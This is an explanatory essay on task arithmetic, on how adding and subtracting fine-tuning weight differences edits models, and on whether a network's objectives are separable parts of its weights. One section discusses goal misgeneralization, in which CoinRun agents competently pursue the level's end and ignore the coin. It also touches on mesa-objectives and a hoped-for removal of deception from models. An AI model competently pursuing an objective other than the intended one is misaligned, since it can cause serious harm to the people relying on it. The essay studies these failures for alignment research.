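# Task arithmetic and whether a neural network's objectives are separable parts of its weights

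## What task vectors are, and what would count as a separable objective

Task arithmetic is a way of changing what a neural network does by adding and subtracting weights. The weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine the network's output for any input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, computes a single number for the size of the mismatch (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Large models are usually trained in two stages. Pre-training on a broad mass of text or images produces a base model, and fine-tuning then trains that model more briefly on something narrower, such as legal documents or satellite photographs. In this literature, a task is a dataset together with the loss that fine-tuning minimises on it.

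Write θ0 for the weights of the base model and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning. The task vector is the difference between them:

τ = θ_ft − θ0

It has one entry for every weight in the network, and each entry gives how far fine-tuning moved that weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed treating this difference as something one can apply to a model at will:

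θ_new = θ0 + ατ

The number α is the scaling coefficient. If fine-tuning moves the weights of a hypothetical three-weight network from (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) to (0.6, −1.2, 1.7), the task vector is (0.1, 0, −0.3). Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned network, and setting it to 0.5 gives weights halfway between the original and fine-tuned ones. Setting it to −1 gives (0.4, −1.2, 2.3), a network that no training run produced, in which the first and third weights have moved in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

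Subtracting a task vector, called negation, is meant to weaken the behaviour the vector came from. For example, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector to get a less toxic model. Adding a task vector gives a model a task, and adding several, each with its own coefficient, is one way to merge fine-tuned models. These edits require no further training. Experimenters also measure a control task, which the edit should leave alone, to check for damage elsewhere.

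Subtracting one network's weights from another's makes sense only if weights in the same position do the same job in both networks. Networks that start from different random weights can compute nearly the same function with their internal units in a different order, so weights in the same position can do unrelated jobs. Fine-tuning largely keeps the order that pre-training established. Accordingly, in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) name a shared base model as the most important factor in whether two models' weights can be blended without a jump in loss.

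LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains far fewer numbers than ordinary fine-tuning, produces its task vector directly. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the base weights and learn only a correction to them. Networks store most of their weights in large grids, or matrices. For each chosen matrix W0, LoRA learns a change BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in the language model GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, but Hu and colleagues found that a correction of rank one or two could be enough, which takes fewer than 50,000 numbers. A user can add BA to W0, subtract it again and add another task's correction instead. BA is the task vector for that matrix, though it can change the matrix in only a few directions.

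Task arithmetic operates in weight space, so it changes the network once and the change applies to every later input. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and instead shifts the network's activations towards a chosen concept while the network runs (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026, *Steering by Influence*). Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between a given input and its output.

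### An agent that kept its skill and missed the coin

The word "task" can obscure a difference that matters for what a task vector might contain, as the simple platform game CoinRun illustrates. An agent (here, a network that picks moves from the pixels on the screen) starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns the only reward, 10. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a wide variety of computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

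The task, behaviour, capability and objective are distinct in this example. The task was the set of training levels with its reward for coins, which take the place of a dataset and loss for an agent that learns from reward. The behaviour was what an observer would have seen on the screen, a figure running and jumping to the right. The capability was skill at getting through levels, which the agent kept when the coin was moved. The objective, meaning what the behaviour was directed at across situations, was the end of the level. During training, nobody could have distinguished this objective from the intended one, because both required the same moves.

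Even afterwards, interpreting the results takes some care, because an agent that runs through the whole level will hit many coins by accident. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have just been better at dodging monsters and lava, so its score isn't clear evidence of partial success.

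Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong objective the agent had learned, "move right" or "move to the wall". They made the end wall permeable, and the agent passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But their agents also had a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the learning of the part that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to its estimates. One small system had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, which suggests that a network's weights may not contain a single objective.

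*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical paper that predates the experiment, distinguishes what training selects a system for from what the system itself pursues, if it pursues anything. A mesa-objective is the criterion a network uses to score options when it runs an internal search. A behavioural objective is more loosely defined as whatever a system's behaviour appears to aim at. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which has a behavioural objective in the sense that it keeps water in the bottle, though it runs no search. The objective in the CoinRun example is also behavioural. A network could therefore have a clear and stable objective, as judged by its behaviour, without any part of its weights holding that objective.

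### Why one would want objectives to be parts

An agent that fails through incompetence causes accidents, but Langosco and colleagues point out that one that competently pursues the wrong objective can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. This danger grows as the agent becomes more skilled.

The best-supported remedies so far act on the training data. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, automate the search for informative levels. An adversary keeps choosing levels on which the agent falls furthest short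 of the best achievable score, and these tend to be the ones where the intended goal and its substitute call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the method assumes the developer can train in these revealing situations and that the reward is reliable there. Those conditions are easy to arrange for a platform game but may not be for a system at work in the world.

If objectives were separable parts of the weights, there would be a more direct route: take out "go right", put in "get the coin", and leave the jumping alone. John Wentworth argues for a version of this in the essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Suppose a trained network contains a general-purpose search process that accepts any target, and suppose researchers can find it. Then they can write in the target they want, and the inner alignment problem, the mismatch between the objective used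 in training and the one the network ends up with, disappears. (Choosing a good target remains as hard as before.)

Commenters on the essay doubted that a capable system's objective can be separated so neatly from its skills, citing the chess engine Stockfish as one example. Much of Stockfish's strength lies in specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win, and in tables of solved endgames. If its goal were instead to own as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the tables and most of the rules would be useless. In a system built like that, most of the skill is specific to the objective and would be lost with it. The reply was that many useful shortcuts depend on the surroundings and hardly at all on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps in finding a way through a maze whatever the destination. Each description fits some possible network, and I see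 no way to tell by reasoning alone which one fits the networks that training produces.

 Editing weights is one way to find out.

Some alignment researchers took an interest in task arithmetic for this reason. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) studied the activations of another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that looks for cheese. They recorded the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, subtracted that difference as the agent ran, and found that the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. They called task arithmetic a "dual" of their own technique and considered the two complementary and both useful for alignment. They expressed a faint hope that it might some day be possible to "subtract out the deception" from a model, but added that it probably would not be.

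In their example, the subtracted vector also worked in other mazes when the cheese was in the same spot or close by, but it usually failed otherwise. The edit therefore seems more likely to have hidden the cheese at one location than to have removed a general attraction to cheese, although the two look much alike on the screen.

### Two readings of the same arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues describe capabilities as things one can add or delete modularly. The modular reading of task arithmetic extends this from capabilities to objectives. On this view, fine-tuning writes something specific into the weights, such as a tendency to seek coins or to write abusively, in a form that keeps its meaning when one moves it, reverses it or combines it with others. This is plausible because a base model already has many skills and concepts, so fine-tuning may have little to do except direct them toward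 a goal. A small weight change that did only that would be much like a part. The CoinRun agent shows that skill and objective can separate, at least in behaviour.

The other explanation doesn't require the network to have separable parts. Fine-tuning typically changes the weights only a little, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough change. Doubling the change then doubles the effect, reversing it reverses the effect, and the effects of two changes add. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, trace this explanation to several earlier studies. If it is right, addition and negation should work for anything fine-tuning teaches, whether a goal, a dialect or a list of capital cities, so their success is not evidence about how the network stores objectives.

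A network's outputs might respond in proportion to small weight changes while particular directions of change also correspond to particular objectives. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes the field's premise as the idea that simple linear operations on weights can cause "targeted transformations" in what a network computes. Proportionality doesn't explain why the transformations would be targeted, because the effects of two weight changes can add up exactly even if each change alters many unrelated behaviors. A targeted change also doesn't necessarily correspond to an objective. A weight change that affected only how the network handles photographs of cars would be a separable part, but one tied to a kind of input, whereas an objective ought to show up across many kinds.

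### Five tests

Suppose someone fine-tunes a copy of the trained CoinRun agent on levels with scattered coins until it pursues the coins, then subtracts the original weights from the new ones. Several conditions would have to hold before the resulting "coin vector" could sensibly be called a separable objective.

1. The edit works on inputs unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The agent should go after coins in layouts and surroundings that fine-tuning never included. If it does so only in near-copies of the fine-tuning levels, the vector more likely holds a collection of responses.

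2. The edit leaves capability intact. An agent that stops running to the right because it can no longer jump has lost a skill, and its objective may be just what it was. Negation needs this check most, because almost any damage to a network will make a complex behaviour rarer. A control task helps, provided that it draws on the skills in question; good scores on something unrelated prove little.

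3. The edit carries over to a model with different skills. Take a second agent from the same base, one that further training has taught to swim, and add the coin vector to it. If it swims to the coins, then what moved across was not bound up with running and jumping, which is the possibility that the Stockfish objection raises. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the second agent's weights may simply have drifted too far for the vector to fit.

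4. The edit combines with other edits. Add the coin vector together with a vector for keeping away from a certain enemy, and the agent should do both. Parts ought to behave like this. So ought any two sufficiently small weight changes, and for that reason a success here counts for little by itself.

5. The edit does something that local linearity alone would not predict. Proportional response makes definite forecasts about scaling, reversal and addition, and results that merely match them leave the modular reading no better off. It would gain from an edit that kept working at sizes where proportion had broken down. It would also gain from a comparison in which vectors for objectives transferred cleanly and equally large vectors for, say, vocabulary or factual knowledge did not.

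## Experiments that add, subtract and combine task vectors

The founding experiments, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, covered both language models and image classifiers. The subtraction experiments are the most relevant to whether objectives are separable, because they come closest to removing something unwanted from a network without changing the rest.

### Subtracting toxic text

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on comments from the Civil Comments dataset with toxicity scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. They had both the base and edited models write 1,000 passages each, continuing from the words "I don't care if this is controversial", which made toxic replies more likely. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, classified 4.8% of the base model's passages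 as toxic, compared with 0.8% of the edited model's.

The control task was predicting text from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. The measure of performance is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic passages | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
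| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector applied | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

Ilharco and colleagues tried scaling coefficients from 0 to 1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's. This selection rule partly explains why performance on the control task dropped so little, so the main finding is how far toxicity fell within that limit.

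Gradient ascent changes the weights to raise, rather than lower, the loss on toxic comments. It eliminated toxic passages, but it also pushed perplexity above ten billion, which left the model unable to produce usable text. Fine-tuning on comments that scored below 0.2 for toxicity is a stronger alternative to subtraction. It cut the share of toxic passages to 1.8%, but raised perplexity slightly more than subtraction did.

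The effect was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Medium, the toxic share fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. In GPT-2 Small, it fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, while a random vector lowered it to 3.2%. With 1,000 passages per model, the difference between 32 toxic passages and 25 could easily be chance, so there is no clear evidence that the toxic vector worked better than a random one in the smallest model.

### Making an image classifier forget

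The image experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it against written labels. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on eight datasets, including car models, textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and subtracted the task vectors from the base model one at a time. In the largest version, ViT-L/14, average accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a broad collection of labelled photographs used as the control task, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. As before, they used the largest coefficient that kept side effects within a limit, which here meant keeping at least 95% of the control accuracy.

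This result replicates well. Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, repeated the experiment and got 19.17% accuracy on the forgotten tasks and 72.09% on ImageNet. They also found that changing fine-tuning settings such as the learning rate moved accuracy on the forgotten task by up to 15 percentage points in the smallest CLIP model. The same dataset can therefore produce different task vectors, and some work much better for negation than others.

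"Forgetting" may be the wrong word for what happened in at least one case. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of ViT-L/14 fell from 76.4% to 2.69%. There are ten digits, so a network that had lost the ability to tell them apart would get about 10% right by guessing, or by giving the same answer every time. To score far below that, a network has to retain some information about which digit is in the picture and give a different answer. On this task, subtraction seems to have turned the network's answers away from the correct label while leaving much of the skill in place. (The two smaller CLIP models ended at about 10% and 17%, which is consistent with real loss.)

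That result is consistent with the modular reading, because a capability appears to have survived while its direction changed, but simple reversal would also produce it. If fine-tuning pushes the output towards the correct label, a large enough step in the opposite direction will push it past the point where all labels are equally likely and towards the wrong ones.

Subtraction worked least well on scenes, where accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%, and on cars, where it fell from 77.8% to 32.0%. These datasets resemble ImageNet, the control task, more than the others do. To test whether this overlap was the cause, Ilharco and colleagues removed the overlapping categories from ImageNet and measured again. The results changed little.

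### What the random vector rules out

In both sets of experiments, Ilharco and colleagues compared the task vector with a random one. For each layer, they drew random numbers and scaled them to the same length as that layer of the task vector. In ViT-L/14, the random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, exactly as much as negating the task vector did, but it lowered accuracy on the target tasks only to 60.9%. Negation reduced target accuracy by more than ten times as much. As the coefficient increased, the random vector lowered both accuracies together, whereas the negated task vector lowered target accuracy first. So an arbitrary change of the same size would not have caused the same forgetting.

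The same control is less informative for GPT-2 Large. The random vector was as long as the toxic vector but changed neither toxicity nor perplexity. The comparison therefore can't rule out that some other change to the weights, raising perplexity by half a point, would also make toxic passages rarer.

Comparing a task vector with a random vector also can't show whether the task vector encodes an objective or something else learned in fine-tuning. A vector from fine-tuning on cooking recipes would presumably also change how a model writes recipes more than a random vector would. Beating a random vector shows that a task vector is specific to its training data in some way. Other task vectors of similar length would be more informative controls, for example one from fine-tuning on comments that are just as informal and opinionated but inoffensive.

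A less prominent result from the same paper makes subtraction look less like the removal of a part. Ilharco and colleagues tried moving only part of the way from the base model towards the one trained by gradient ascent, and this gave a better trade-off between forgetting and side effects than negation did. If a task vector corresponded to a component of the network, we would expect subtracting it to give the best trade-off.

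Negating a task vector worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had greatly improved accuracy, and worst where the base model was already good. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that a small improvement gives a less clear direction to reverse. They acknowledge as a limitation that the more strongly a model already shows a behaviour, the harder it is to remove by this method. This is awkward for alignment, because a finished model would already have any unwanted objective that needed removing.

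### What a toxic vector contains

The toxicity experiment trained the model only to predict the next word of toxic comments. A model can get better at that without acquiring any aim of hurting or insulting people. Such an aim should also show up in harmful advice or politely worded cruelty. Ilharco and colleagues tested a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, and saw a similar drop in toxicity, though plenty remained on the hardest prompts. But that test also scores the wording of short passages. These results support describing what was subtracted as a kind of text, and calling it an objective goes well beyond them.

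Toxic comments also resemble other text in that they are in English, mostly follow its grammar, and respond to something someone else wrote. Fine-tuning on them could change how the network handles any of these features. If so, subtracting the vector would remove some general ability along with the toxicity, and later experiments on larger models suggest that it does.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, tried to remove harmful answers from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers, subtracted the task vector, and had GPT-4 judge the edited model's replies. The share of harmful replies fell only from 57% to 35% on questions from the fine-tuning data, and from 55% to 39% on new questions. Perplexity on ordinary questions rose from 19.8 to 72.2. In the 13-billion-parameter version,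 perplexity rose much less, from 19.5 to 26.4, but 37% of replies were still harmful.

Their remedy was to add two goals to the bad model's training, while still training it to give harmful answers to harmful questions. The first was to give harmful answers that belonged to different questions, so that a question about one crime might get instructions for another. The second was to make its predictions on ordinary questions as different as possible from the base model's. They then subtracted the difference between this model's weights and the base model's. Harmful replies fell to 3%, and perplexity on ordinary questions was 24.9.

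Each addition had a separate effect. Without the mismatched answers, the harmful share rose back to 28.5%. This suggests that the plain vector had mostly captured links between particular questions and answers, and that more varied training data produced a vector with a more general effect. Of the results in this section, this more general vector comes closest to something like a disposition.

The second addition suggests the opposite. Liu and colleagues deliberately included poor performance on ordinary questions in the vector, and subtracting it protected ordinary performance. Without this component, perplexity was 30.5 instead of 24.9. Being bad at ordinary questions is not plausibly a separable objective stored in the weights. Subtraction still reverses it, as expected if small weight changes can be reversed whatever they encode.

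The edit may also have damaged the model in other ways. Liu and colleagues used BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare the edited model's answers to ordinary questions with the original model's. Despite the edited model's low perplexity, its answers were evidently no longer similar. The original model's own answers scored 0.85, while those after plain subtraction scored −1.34 and those after the improved method scored −1.21.

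A more recent method tries to remove the general content from the vector itself. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) splits each task vector into a part that it shares with other task vectors and a part that is unique to it. In each layer, a task vector is a matrix that can change the layer's output only in certain directions. The method projects the directions of one task vector onto those of another. Directions that both vectors share stay nearly unchanged, while directions that belong to only one of them shrink. Directions that score above 0.85, where 1 means complete overlap, count as shared. The method treats the rest as unique and subtracts only that part.

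Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic text and compared the resulting vector with those of seven public models, whose training data included physics books and material on the Roman Empire. Subtracting only the part unique to the toxic vector lowered the toxicity score on ToxiGen, a benchmark of implicit hate speech, from 79.1 to 32.1. (The "47%" in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points.) Subtracting the whole vector lowered the score only to 73.1. It also did more damage to general knowledge and reasoning, lowering the average on four control tests from 35.9 to 31.5. Subtracting only the unique part lowered that average to 34.2 or 34.7, depending on which of two toxic datasets supplied the vector.

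Damirchi and colleagues blame the shared component for the failure of plain subtraction, and one of their experiments supports this. Performance on the control tests suffered most when they used only two task vectors to identify the shared component, and suffered less when they used more. So the plain toxic vector probably did contain something that other tasks depend on. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the figures for plain subtraction come from an earlier paper and the fine-tuning may have differed.

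Plain subtraction cut the score on RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4 to 17.3 but barely changed the score on ToxiGen. If it had weakened one general tendency to be toxic, both scores would probably have fallen. The gap is easier to explain if the two benchmarks elicit different kinds of text.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP up to 30 times on the same dataset with different settings, then built a task vector from only the weights that moved in the same direction every time, roughly 5 to 10% of the total. Subtracting this sparse vector from the smallest CLIP model reduced its accuracy on cars from 59.6% to 27.4%, while subtracting the average of all the vectors reduced it to 31.7%. Subtracting only the changes to the other weights, on which the runs disagreed, still reduced it to 40.2%. The weights that moved consistently were therefore the most effective to subtract, but the others also contributed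 to the effect.

### Analogies between tasks

If a task vector mixes several things, one can try to isolate the interesting one by subtracting a second vector that shares the rest. Ilharco and colleagues did this with what they called task analogies. In their main example, they wanted a model that could tell positive from negative restaurant and business reviews on Yelp, but used no Yelp reviews with positive or negative labels for training. They did have labelled reviews from Amazon, and unlabelled text from both sites. They built the missing vector like this:

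τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + [τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)]

The two vectors in brackets came from training the model to predict the unlabelled text. Their difference should cancel what reviews have in common and leave what distinguishes Yelp's from Amazon's. Ilharco and colleagues gave the sentiment vector and the text vectors separate coefficients, and found that weighting the sentiment vector more heavily worked better.

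The formula improved accuracy slightly. For the smallest of three versions of T5, a language model from Google, accuracy on Yelp was 88.6% after fine-tuning on Amazon alone, 89.9% with the analogy and 91.1% after fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. The largest version had little room to improve, with corresponding accuracies of 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.5%. The best result was in the other direction, from Yelp to Amazon, where the analogy raised the middle-sized model's accuracy from 90.8% to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% reached with labelled data.

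The second example used photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. To improve a classifier on sketches of lions, for example, without training on any, one adds the vector for photographs of lions to the vector for sketches of dogs, then subtracts the vector for photographs of dogs. Averaged over three CLIP models and four target groups, accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points over the base model, about as much as one would gain by collecting and labelling a hundred examples of the target group.

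However, the average combines very different gains. Across the three models, accuracy rose by about 6 points on sketches but only half a point on photographs, where CLIP was already good and had less room to improve. The reported comparison is also with the untouched base model, and a network trained on sketches of dogs may be better at sketches in general, including those of lions. Showing that the analogy itself helps would require testing the sketch-of-dogs vector on its own. The Yelp experiment is stronger in this respect because its comparison model had already been trained on the Amazon data.

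A third experiment recreated a famous example from research on word meanings, in which "king" equals "queen" plus "man" minus "woman". Ilharco and colleagues collected 50 pictures for each of the four words. Because CLIP had already learned these words, they trained it to label each category as "something" instead. Combining three of the vectors raised accuracy on the fourth category from 0% to between 96% and 100% in the largest model, and ImageNet accuracy fell by no more than one point. But the network never had to distinguish kings from queens. All three vectors came from training it to label pictures of people as "something", and the only alternative labels were ImageNet's thousand categories, so learning to apply "something" to any picture of a person would have been enough.

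Still, the combined vector improves performance on data for which nobody trained a vector, which requires at least some regularity in how fine-tuning changes the weights for related tasks. This regularity concerns properties of the input (the source of a review or the style of a picture), and none of the analogies transferred an aim from one setting to another.

### Adding tasks together

For addition, Ilharco and colleagues again used the eight CLIP tasks and expressed each result as a share of the accuracy that a specialist model gets on its own task. A single model made by adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the eight datasets together. The loss can be much larger. For the smallest CLIP model, Damirchi and colleagues list an average accuracy of 69.0%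 when all eight vectors are added, against 90.5% for the specialists.

The method also worked on models that other people had fine-tuned. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six such versions of T5, for tasks as different as summarising news and classifying film reviews. Adding their task vectors in pairs kept 96.7% of the fine-tuned models' performance.

Ilharco and colleagues also compared averaging the weights of two specialists with running both and averaging their outputs. Over many pairs of tasks, the accuracies of the two procedures had a correlation of 0.99. The procedures are exactly equivalent when a network's output responds linearly to changes in its weights. Local linearity would therefore lead us to expect pairwise addition to succeed, and its success gives no additional support to the idea of separable parts.

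Since then, merging has moved from image classifiers to large language models, where Song and Zheng describe it as a mainstream part of development. Merged models have topped public leaderboards, but the results of systematic tests have been less encouraging.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, compared six merging methods on four language models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they downloaded 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions, merged random selections and tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks. Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, was the only one that reliably and noticeably improved on the base model. With task arithmetic, merging two versions beat the base model only 49% of the time, but merging six or more always did, and merging all 12 gave an average gain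 of about one percentage point.

That gain doesn't show that one model had accumulated twelve skills. The benchmarks measure general knowledge and reasoning, and three quarters of the fine-tuned models scored lower on them than their base model. Hitit and colleagues explain that task arithmetic in effect averages the vectors, which keeps the merged model close to the base. Averaging may cancel much of the damage from each fine-tuning and leave a small improvement that several of them shared. When Hitit and colleagues merged models with clearly distinct roles, in mathematics and medicine, the combined model did about as well in each field as a merge of specialists from that field alone.

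In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) examine whether individual skills survive a merge. They fine-tuned eight Llama, Qwen and T5 models on eight language tasks and merged the specialists that came from the same base. With task arithmetic, the merged models lost between 14% and 34% of the specialists' accuracy on average. They also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA versions of Mistral-7B. In two thirds of the groups, performance on the worst-affected task dropped by more than 30%. Only one group kept performance on every task within 10% of the original.

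Some tasks lost far more accuracy than others. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive or negative fell only from 96.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy on WNLI, a yes-or-no test of what a pronoun refers to, fell from 78.9% to 22.5%, well below chance. Other merging methods failed on much the same tasks. In their statistical analysis, Cao and colleagues found that the task had a very large effect on the loss, but they detected no effect from the choice of method. In one of the random groups, replacing a single incompatible task reduced the worst loss from 71% to 18%.

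Dilution may explain some of this. Cao and colleagues' merging formula averages the task vectors, so each of the eight is added at an eighth of its full strength. Ilharco and colleagues had found that coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5 were close to the best in many cases. But dilution can't explain all of it, because certain combinations also failed when Cao and colleagues merged only two models, each at half strength.

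These failures count against the view that every task vector is a self-contained part that can be added to a model regardless of what else the model contains. They are less of a problem for local linearity, under which task vectors' unwanted effects on other tasks' inputs add up along with their intended effects. Fine-tuning may also have moved these models too far for the linear approximation to apply.

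## The explanation from locally linear fine-tuning

The argument from local linearity takes only a few lines of calculus, which also show when a merge should fail.

### Why small weight changes add up

Write f(x; θ) for one of a network's outputs, such as the score an image classifier gives to the label "car", when the input is x and the weights are θ. If a task vector τ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the output after the edit:

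f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·τ

The gradient ∇f has one entry for every weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of τ and summing the products gives the change in the output. The gradient depends on the input and the base model but not on τ, so the effects of task vectors add and scale in the same way for any tasks A and B. For example, if τ_A alone would raise the score for "car" by 0.2 and τ_B alone would lower it by 0.5, adding both lowers it by 0.3. Subtracting τ_A lowers the score by 0.2, and adding half of τ_A raises it by 0.1.

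The next term in the expansion is ½τᵀHτ, where H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Each entry of H gives the rate at which the output's sensitivity to one weight changes as another weight moves. With two task vectors, this term becomes

½(τ_A + τ_B)ᵀH(τ_A + τ_B) = ½τ_AᵀHτ_A + ½τ_BᵀHτ_B + τ_AᵀHτ_B

Each of the first two parts depends on only one vector. The last part, τ_AᵀHτ_B, is the leading interaction term. Halving both vectors halves the first-order effects but cuts this term to a quarter, so interactions shrink quickly as task vectors get shorter. Higher-order terms shrink even faster. *HyperFix* (2026), which proposes a correction for merged models, proves that low-order terms dominate the needed correction when task vectors are short and the loss is smooth.

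A network can combine task vectors almost perfectly even if its response to each one is strongly nonlinear, as long as the interaction terms are close to zero. Two vectors at right angles can still interact strongly, because the formula multiplies one of them by H before taking their dot product.

H also varies with the input, so two vectors may interact on one prompt and not on another. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) measures this in language models by adding two task vectors to the base model in 49 combinations of scaling coefficients, each from 0 to 1.2. For each prompt, it records how far the output departs from additivity, relative to how far the output has moved from the base model's. The main analysis first rescales all the vectors to the same length, because greater length alone tends to increase interaction.

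### A model with two weights

A model far too simple to have an objective can still show both success and failure. It has two inputs and two weights, and both weights start at zero:

f = w1x1 + w2x2

Task A is a single training example with input (1, 0) and target 2. The second weight has no effect on this input, so fine-tuning changes only the first, and τ_A = (2, 0). Task B has input (0, 1) and target −3, so τ_B = (0, −3). Adding both vectors, which sum to (2, −3), to the base model gives the correct output on both tasks. Subtracting τ_A from the base model moves its output on A from 0 to −2, further from the target, and leaves its output on B unchanged. By the standards of Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, these would be a perfect merge and a perfect negation. The shift away from A's target is much like what happened with CLIP, where subtraction pushed accuracy on handwritten digits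 below chance.

Task C has input (1, 1) and target 1. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent moves them equally and τ_C = (0.5, 0.5). Adding τ_A and τ_C gives weights of (2.5, 0.5). The merged model predicts 2.5 on A, where the target is 2, and 3 on C, where the target is 1. Weights of (2, −1) would solve both tasks, but adding the vectors doesn't produce those weights.

This model is exactly linear in its weights, so H is zero and there is no interaction term. The effects of the two vectors therefore add exactly, but the merge still fails because each vector also changes the output on the other task's input. The merged model would work only if each vector left the output on the other task's inputs unchanged, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement.

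### Task vectors as gradients

The toy model also helps to explain a theoretical result from Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. They consider full-batch gradient descent, in which the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss over the entire dataset before it moves the weights. One epoch, meaning one pass through the data, is then a single step. With learning rate η and loss L, the task vector after that step is

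τ = −η∇L(θ0)

Adding the vectors for A and B with scaling coefficient α gives

θ0 + α(τ_A + τ_B) = θ0 − αη(∇L_A(θ0) + ∇L_B(θ0))

The right-hand side is one step of joint training on both datasets, with learning rate αη. So after one epoch, merging separately trained models gives the same weights as training one model on both datasets. Developers routinely train one network on several datasets, and nobody takes the success of this training as evidence that the network stores each dataset's objective in a separate part of its weights.

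By the same algebra, negating a one-step task vector is exactly one step of gradient ascent, which ruined GPT-2 Large when Ilharco and colleagues ran it for many steps. Gradient ascent recomputes the gradient at each step and has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit. A task vector has a fixed length, set by a training run whose updates shrank as the loss fell. That may be much of the reason why subtracting a task vector does less damage than gradient ascent.

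The exact result covers only one step, where it comes close to restating the definition of gradient descent. For longer training, Zhou and colleagues prove that

θ_merged = θ_joint + η²C + O(η³)

The gap has no term proportional to η. Its leading part, C, multiplies the curvature of each task's loss by the accumulated difference between that task's own gradient and the joint one. The mechanism is visible in tasks A and C above. Take half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5:

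| | Trained separately, then added | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| After two steps | (2, 0.5) | (1.25, 0) |
| At convergence | (2.5, 0.5) | (2, −1) |

After the first step, the joint model's output on C is 2, which is too high, so the second step lowers it. The model trained only on C has reached its target, so it stops changing. Neither separate run can correct an error that appears only when someone adds their results.

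*DisTaC* (2025) gives a related derivation for models trained to convergence. The gradient of the loss is zero at convergence, so a short task vector τ approximately satisfies g + H_L τ = 0, where g is the loss gradient at the base model and H_L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The vector is therefore a step adjusted for curvature. In the toy model, the downhill directions for A and C are (2, 0) and (1, 1), but C's loss is twice as steeply curved, so its vector is half as long as it would be with A's curvature. The sum of the converged vectors therefore no longer points in the direction of joint training's first step.

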